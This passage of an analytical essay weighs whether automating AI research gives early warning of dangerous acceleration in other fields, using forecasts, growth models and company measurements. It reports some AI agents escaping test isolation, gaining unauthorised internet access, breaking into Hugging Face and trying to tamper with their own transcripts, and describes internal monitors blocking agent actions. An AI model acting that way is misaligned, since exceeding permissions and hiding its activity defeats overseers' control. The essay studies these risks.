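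Biology is the main exception. OpenAI's highest biological threshold covers a model that could carry out the whole process of making a dangerous agent without people when connected to laboratory equipment. That would be automated research outside AI, though in one narrow field. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon of this kind. In February it rated this risk "low", with substantial uncertainty, which was higher than its rating for automated research in general.

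A company could run a similar test in other fields, asking whether its model can replace the few people who know how to design a quiet submarine propeller or a stable superconducting film. Examiners would be hard to find, because many of those people work for governments or military contractors and may not discuss what they know.

### Forecasts about science

Forecasters outside the companies have addressed science more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in industry. In results published in November 2025, the panel considered three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the fastest, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and independently develops cures for cancer. The experts gave this scenario a 23% chance of being the closest to reality. They gave a 28% chance to the slowest,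 in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform much.

The 23% is an imperfect measure of expectations about science, because the fastest scenario also has AI writing prize-winning novels and outperforming every human programmer. Someone who expected rapid progress in chemistry but only mediocre AI novels had to guess which scenario was closest to their view.

In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that this would dramatically speed up technological progress worldwide, for example by a factor of ten, as in the submarine scenario. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Most respondents therefore expected a long delay between very capable AI and much faster technological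 progress. However, they were experts on AI and had no special knowledge of how long it takes to test a drug or build a factory.

Small changes in wording can shift experts' forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every *occupation*, they gave a date of 2116, 69 years later, though the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

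Surveys of working scientists have mostly covered how useful AI is. In a 2023 survey by *Nature*, more than half of about 1,600 researchers expected AI tools to be very important or essential to their field within a decade. *Nature* had emailed over 40,000 scientists, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. In 2025 the publisher Wiley surveyed more than 2,400 researchers and found that more of them used AI than a year earlier but that they rated its abilities lower. In 2024, respondents thought AI already outperformed people in over half of the uses Wiley listed, but in 2025 they thought so for under a third. A tool such as email can be essential to a field without making it much faster, so neither survey measures how much acceleration scientists expect.

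### How earlier forecasts fared

Some older forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Hypermind, in the first row below, is a forecasting platform that paid its most accurate participants. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Date and forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, Hypermind participants | Best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
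| 2022, FRI tournament | Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (AI experts) | Yes, in July 2025 |
| 2023, AI researchers | When could AI solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem? | Even odds by about 2050 | Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 |
| Early 2025, biosecurity experts | When will AI match a top team of virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions? | Mostly after 2030 | About April 2025 |
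| 2025, economists and AI experts | How much will AI shorten experienced programmers' tasks? | 39% and 38% | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Before the 2025 laboratory trial, biologists and forecasters | How many novices with AI will complete the core tasks? | 27% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would solve problems or answer questions on a computer (the first four rows), but overestimated how much people would achieve with its help (the last two). The trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better. Still, someone who predicted faster laboratory research directly from test scores would have made both errors, and could have been roughly right only if the errors happened to cancel out.

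Six examples are too few to establish a rule, and surprising misses attract more attention than successes. But company leaders have also been too optimistic about physical work. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, hoped to have drugs designed with AI in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later he expected the first trials by the end of 2026.

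This record gives some reason to expect codebreaking and other computer-based work to advance sooner than the median expert predicts, and submarine sensors or new reactors to take longer than enthusiasts predict. It also makes it hard to know whether to adjust the 23% from FRI's panel up or down. Past errors on test scores suggest the figure is too low, but cures for cancer need clinical trials, where optimists have usually been disappointed.

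### Judging from private evidence

Forecasts have a clear advantage over risk ratings such as "very low" because anybody can score them afterwards. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad scored $(1-0.023)^2$, or about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. If Anthropic had given a percentage in February for the chance that a model would cross its threshold within a year, and had made several such forecasts, outsiders could have compared them with events and learned how far to trust the next one.

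Until then, bad news from a developer deserves more weight than good news. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If it has, there is a 60% chance that the company will still report that it has not, because its tests miss the ability or because it has a reason to doubt them. If it has not, there is only a 2% chance that the company will wrongly report that it has. With these invented figures, a reassuring report lowers the outsider's estimate from 10% to about 6%, while an alarming one raises it to 69%. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's admission that it had become less confident is more informative than its rating.

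Honest companies can also overlook things. For 11 months, Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Its February report had not considered those platforms. After finding the gap, Anthropic changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi adds that Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing and broke into real websites three times, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Companies could similarly miss signs that customers were using their models to speed up weapons research.

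Outside review helps, but Anthropic controls much of the process. Its policy requires a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for AI research and leaves out so much that the public could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it wrongly decides that one has not, no review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at any time but did not for the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the February review. It removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive details.

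A review would also need experts from outside the AI industry. METR said it lacked the expertise to compare automating AI research with automating cyber or weapons research. The people best placed to judge whether a model could speed up nuclear warhead design work at places such as Los Alamos, and a government that asked them would probably classify their answer.

METR could agree with the February rating largely because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months. Anthropic's staff already use Model 2 heavily, but the company has no plans to release it, so outsiders will not be able to check it in the same way.

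## Whether AI research is automated first

Anthropic treats the automation of AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, such as energy and weapons. This assumes that AI research comes first, which could mean that it is the first field AI automates, the first it greatly speeds up, or the first in which AI's work becomes dangerous.

The same field need not be first in all three ways. Protein-structure prediction sped up enormously while people still did almost all the other work in biology. A single cyberattack can do great damage even if computer security research has not sped up. For a warning system, the order in which fields become dangerous matters most, because a low reading for AI research is reassuring only if no other field becomes dangerous earlier.

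### The case for AI research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI may well automate AI research before most other work. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, are among the co-authors. So are Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who know the work firsthand but whose companies benefit if people think it is important.

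AI research takes place mostly on computers, and much of it has a clear measure of success. A researcher can change some training code, train a small model overnight and see in the morning whether it makes fewer errors. An AI system can do the same and learn from thousands of such attempts. In biology, it would usually have to wait much longer for each result.

AI companies also have more data on their own work than on anyone else's, and their staff know which tasks suit the models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An employee of a leading AI company said there that he had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand new practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. The companies also have a strong motive, since faster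 AI research would put them ahead of their competitors. And they can put an improved model to work on its successor almost at once, without the wait for manufacturing that a better chip requires.

Some forecasts predict that AI research will be automated within a few years. Chan and colleagues extrapolate a recent trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, and find that by mid-2028 AI could do AI research projects that last months. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Even if either forecast is right about the tasks, it could leave out a bottleneck.

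Anthropic worries that much faster AI progress would soon bring on every other threat. This worry could be justified even if another field sped up first. That depends on whether a system that is excellent at AI research would also be good at chemistry or weapons design, and workshop participants disagreed about this. Some thought it obviously would be, while others expected each new field to need its own expensive data, which AI companies do not have.

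Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to uncertainty about how much data an AI system needs to learn an unfamiliar task and how often a field needs serial experiments, in which each result determines what to try next. A system that learned quickly and could practise in simulation might move into other sciences within months. If it needed thousands of real examples and years of trial and error, AI companies could automate their own research long before AI changed fields such as shipbuilding.

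### The condition for accelerating progress

In the growth equation used earlier, $S$ stood for the number of effective researchers, and somebody had to pay for them. If AI does all of AI research, better software supplies its own researchers, since the same chips can run more of them or cleverer ones. Chan and colleagues assume that $S$ rises in proportion to the quality of the software, $A$. The equation then becomes

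$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. As before, $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help and $\beta$ how quickly ideas get harder to find. Everything now depends on the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$. If $r$ is above 1, each improvement adds researchers faster than ideas get harder, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows down, and at exactly 1 it stays steady.

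Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated $r$ for three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Progress would then be ten times faster after about 17 months.

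The result is sensitive to $r$. With $\beta$ unchanged, an $r$ of 1.2 would stretch the 17 months to about 31, and an $r$ of 1.9 would shorten them to about nine. The estimates of $r$ are also very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 for the three subfields. The first two intervals include values below 1, so progress in those subfields might not accelerate at all.

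A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, although Chan and colleagues expect researchers to duplicate some of one another's work. Some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to researchers may have come from computing power, which grew rapidly during the years they studied. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make $r$ look too high. Even if $r$ is right, tenfold progress would take about 23 months with a $\lambda$ of 1, instead of 17.

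The value of $r$ could also be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools. A more capable AI researcher may also be worth more than many mediocre ones.

The calculation leaves out the initial jump in the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about $10^{13}$ tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work, so if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's, the chips could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers. That figure could be ten times too high or too low, but even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of researchers AI companies now employ.

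So many researchers would be of little use without enough computing power for their experiments. A trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If reliable tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given scale, but it also raises the scale at which experiments have to work. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, though, and AI might get better at it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The largest training runs can also take three months or more, and adding researchers would not directly shorten them.

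*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a technology's output helps to produce more of it, and most technologies arguably have one. Self-sustaining acceleration is much rarer. It requires AI systems alone to speed up AI progress, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing for training. Full automation of research does not guarantee this. AI could do every research task at a leading company while progress continued at its present rate, if good ideas became correspondingly harder to find.

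Better AI can speed up AI research, but most other sciences lack such a direct feedback loop. Cheap AI chemists would give battery research one large gain, but better batteries don't speed up battery research, so further gains would have to come from better AI, better instruments or more money. Chips are a partial exception because better chips can run more AI researchers, but building chip factories takes years. The feedback loop is a good reason to watch AI research closely even if another field speeds up first.

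### What companies and outsiders have measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, and did none of the work Anthropic measured fully autonomously.

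The rise is probably too large for measurement error to explain fully, but the exact figure is less reliable. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used AI to help rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. A supervisor can also spend most of a project's time checking what the AI produced, so a task that AI leads may not finish much sooner.

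Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. In its August assessment, Anthropic did not think AI had yet doubled the pace of its research.

Outside measurements also show little acceleration. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of AI capabilities. The best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. But IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests suggest a faster trend since its Mythos models. A steady rise in an index is also only weak evidence of a steady pace of research, because later points may be harder to gain. Most of the growth in AI-led work at Anthropic happened in the last few months, and its effects may not have reached published models.

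Researchers disagree about how large a productivity gain would double the speed of AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it observed with Mythos, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this and offers a guess of about fivefold. If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain makes AI progress about 30% faster on Anthropic's figure and about 80% faster on Redwood's. The same productivity survey could therefore suggest either a modest speedup or one close to the doubling that Anthropic uses as its threshold.

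More direct evidence comes from asking AI to do a whole piece of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, \$3,000 of model use and computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's results as they would any submission.

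The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents proposed approaches much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

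Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written them. Stronger models have also come out since. But the pattern matches an earlier experiment, in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for about as long as two human researchers. According to IFP, the models improved performance by 97% and the researchers by 23%. A program could score every attempt in that experiment, but nobody can write a program that recognises a good paper.

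It therefore seems that AI can largely take over some parts of AI research but still does others badly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them 15 months later. Such benchmarks include only work that is easy to score. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

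More data of this kind may not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect explosive progress tend to see each bottleneck as a temporary problem with the tools. Those who expect a plateau think AI is automating the easy tasks first and will soon run out of them. Some also expect research to keep producing new kinds of work for people, in which case the share of research that AI leads could rise for years without reaching 100%.

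### Fields that may already be ahead

Mathematics is arguably ahead of AI research in automation. AI companies have published hundreds of new mathematical results, many with machine-checked proofs, and there is no comparable public list of advances in AI that AI made on its own. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company that found a much better way to train models would probably keep it secret. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in mathematics and cyber operations long before it becomes superhuman in general.

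Cyber operations have most of the same advantages for automation as AI research. The work is digital, public code provides plenty of practice material, and a program meant to break into a computer either works or fails. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cyber tests in isolation found a way to coordinate. They gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with transcripts of their activity. A month later, Anthropic still reported no fully autonomous work in its AI research. Cyber operations may already have come first, if "first" means first to do real harm.

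Automating AI research could also be dangerous in itself, because people may lose track of how each new model was made. A system with harmful aims could then pass them on to its successors. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in a month. Nobody knows how many it should have blocked but missed.

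Chip design also has fast feedback, because software can simulate a circuit before anyone makes it. Whether it counts as separate from AI research depends partly on the definition. Toner and colleagues include better hardware in AI research, while Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. The distinction matters for timing, because a chip that AI designs in a day would still take months to manufacture.

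Specialised tools are a bigger problem for the proxy claim. By 2020 AlphaFold could predict the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them, though no AI system was close to automating AI research. AlphaFold needed one well-defined problem and decades of public structural data, but it did not need to write code or plan experiments.

IFP notes that models can already design working viral genomes. In the best-known case, from 2025, researchers used a specialised model called Evo to produce viruses that infect bacteria. Evo came from the non-profit Arc Institute and its university partners. Most AI models for science likewise come from academic and government institutions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), although few AI discoveries have been confirmed by experiment so far. A company that watches only its own general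 models could miss a dangerous advance made with a specialised model built elsewhere.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating ordinary work across the economy will matter more than automating research. They think formal research explains less of past growth than people tend to assume, and that much of the rest came from investment and from learning on the job. They also think research requires a wide range of abilities, including long-term planning and physical work. An AI system that could do all of it could probably do most other jobs too, and firms would have started using AI for many of those jobs earlier.

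This argument is strong for laboratory science but weaker for AI research, which needs little physical work. It is also mainly about economic value, whereas the balance of power can depend on a single sensor or code. Erdil and Barnett later helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work, so they have a commercial interest in their conclusion. AI companies have a similar interest in the opposite conclusion.

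### What the proxy claim has to show

METR thought the proxy claim was probably right, but its request for an explicit argument sets a demanding standard. METR reasoned that Anthropic must show that the risk is very low in each dangerous field before calling the overall risk very low. Ordinary test scores might be enough in fields where models are still very weak. In other fields, Anthropic could ask specialists who have tried to automate their own work.

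The proxy works only if AI research speeds up before every other dangerous field, which is much less likely than speeding up before most of them. Suppose there are five such fields, and each has an independent 5% chance of speeding up dangerously before AI research does. The chance that at least one of them does so is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. The real chances probably depend on one another, since the same models serve many fields, but a small chance in each field can still add up to a large chance that the proxy fails.

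The table compares eight fields on three features that affect how soon AI could take over the work. The entries are rough judgements, and every field has some problems that are easier and some that are harder than its entries indicate.

| Field | Speed of feedback | Physical work | Data for training AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Minutes to days for small tests, months for the largest training runs | Little, apart from building datacentres | Very detailed, but private to each company |
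| Mathematics | Minutes to hours once a proof is in code | None | Large public literature, fewer machine-checked proofs |
| Cyber operations | Seconds to hours on a test system, longer on real targets | Very little | Plentiful for public software, scarce for secret systems |
| Chips | Hours to days in simulation, months from a factory | Little for design, a great deal for production | Good, but mostly company secrets |
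| Materials | Seconds in simulation, days for a sample, years for durability | Moderate to heavy | Many calculated crystals, few records of failed recipes |
| Biology | Seconds for a protein's shape, weeks in cells, years in patients | Heavy | Rich for genes and proteins, poor for effects in people |
| Energy | Hours in simulation, months or years for batteries and reactors | Heavy | Good for existing batteries, scarce for new reactors |
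| Weapons | Seconds to days in simulation, months or years for full tests | Usually heavy, except for codebreaking | Mostly secret, and almost none for new types |

AI research does well in every column but is not clearly best in the first two. Mathematics has feedback at least as fast and no physical work, and cyber operations come close. AI research stands out because the companies building the models hold the relevant data and have the strongest motive to use it. It is therefore a reasonable early proxy for materials, energy and most weapons, where the physical steps are slow, but a much poorer one for cyber operations and codebreaking.

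### How much warning each order would leave

If AI research speeds up first and its skills carry over slowly to other sciences, the proxy would give governments early warning. They would see AI companies automate their own work months or years before those sciences caught up. Toner and colleagues think such a lag could leave time for new policies. The warning would be longest for slow physical technologies such as submarine sensors.

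The warning could be short if AI progress sped up further AI progress. On Chan and colleagues' central figures, progress would be twice as fast about nine and a half months after full automation, and ten times as fast seven or eight months after that. Anthropic's first two risk reports came out six months apart. At that interval, Anthropic might publish only one report between the doubling that crosses its threshold and the tenfold speed-up. Its policy allows it to act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed, which could add some months of warning if the company makes the forecast and believes it.

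AI companies could also automate their research without making AI progress much faster. Anthropic's threshold would then require strong safeguards even though no surge in other sciences was coming. The safeguards might still be worth having, but governments that had prepared for an intelligence explosion could be slower to respond to the next warning.

If AI advances faster in cyber operations or codebreaking than in AI research, watching for the automation of AI research gives no reliable warning. Companies would have to test those abilities directly and often, including in models they have not released. Even then, a government that had trained or adapted its own model would not have to share its test results with anyone.

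A specialised tool might be easier to anticipate if scientists test it in public. AlphaFold won an international contest in protein-structure prediction in 2018, two years before it approached experimental accuracy, so biologists had some notice. There is no public contest for finding submarines, so a rival would have to rely on later signs such as unexplained purchases and sea trials.

Erdil and Barnett's order would probably give the longest warning, because firms cannot replace millions of workers or build robot factories in secret. The shift in power would then come mainly from production, and foreign governments could follow it in trade figures and satellite images. They could use the time to copy the leader, bargain with it, or act against it while they still could.
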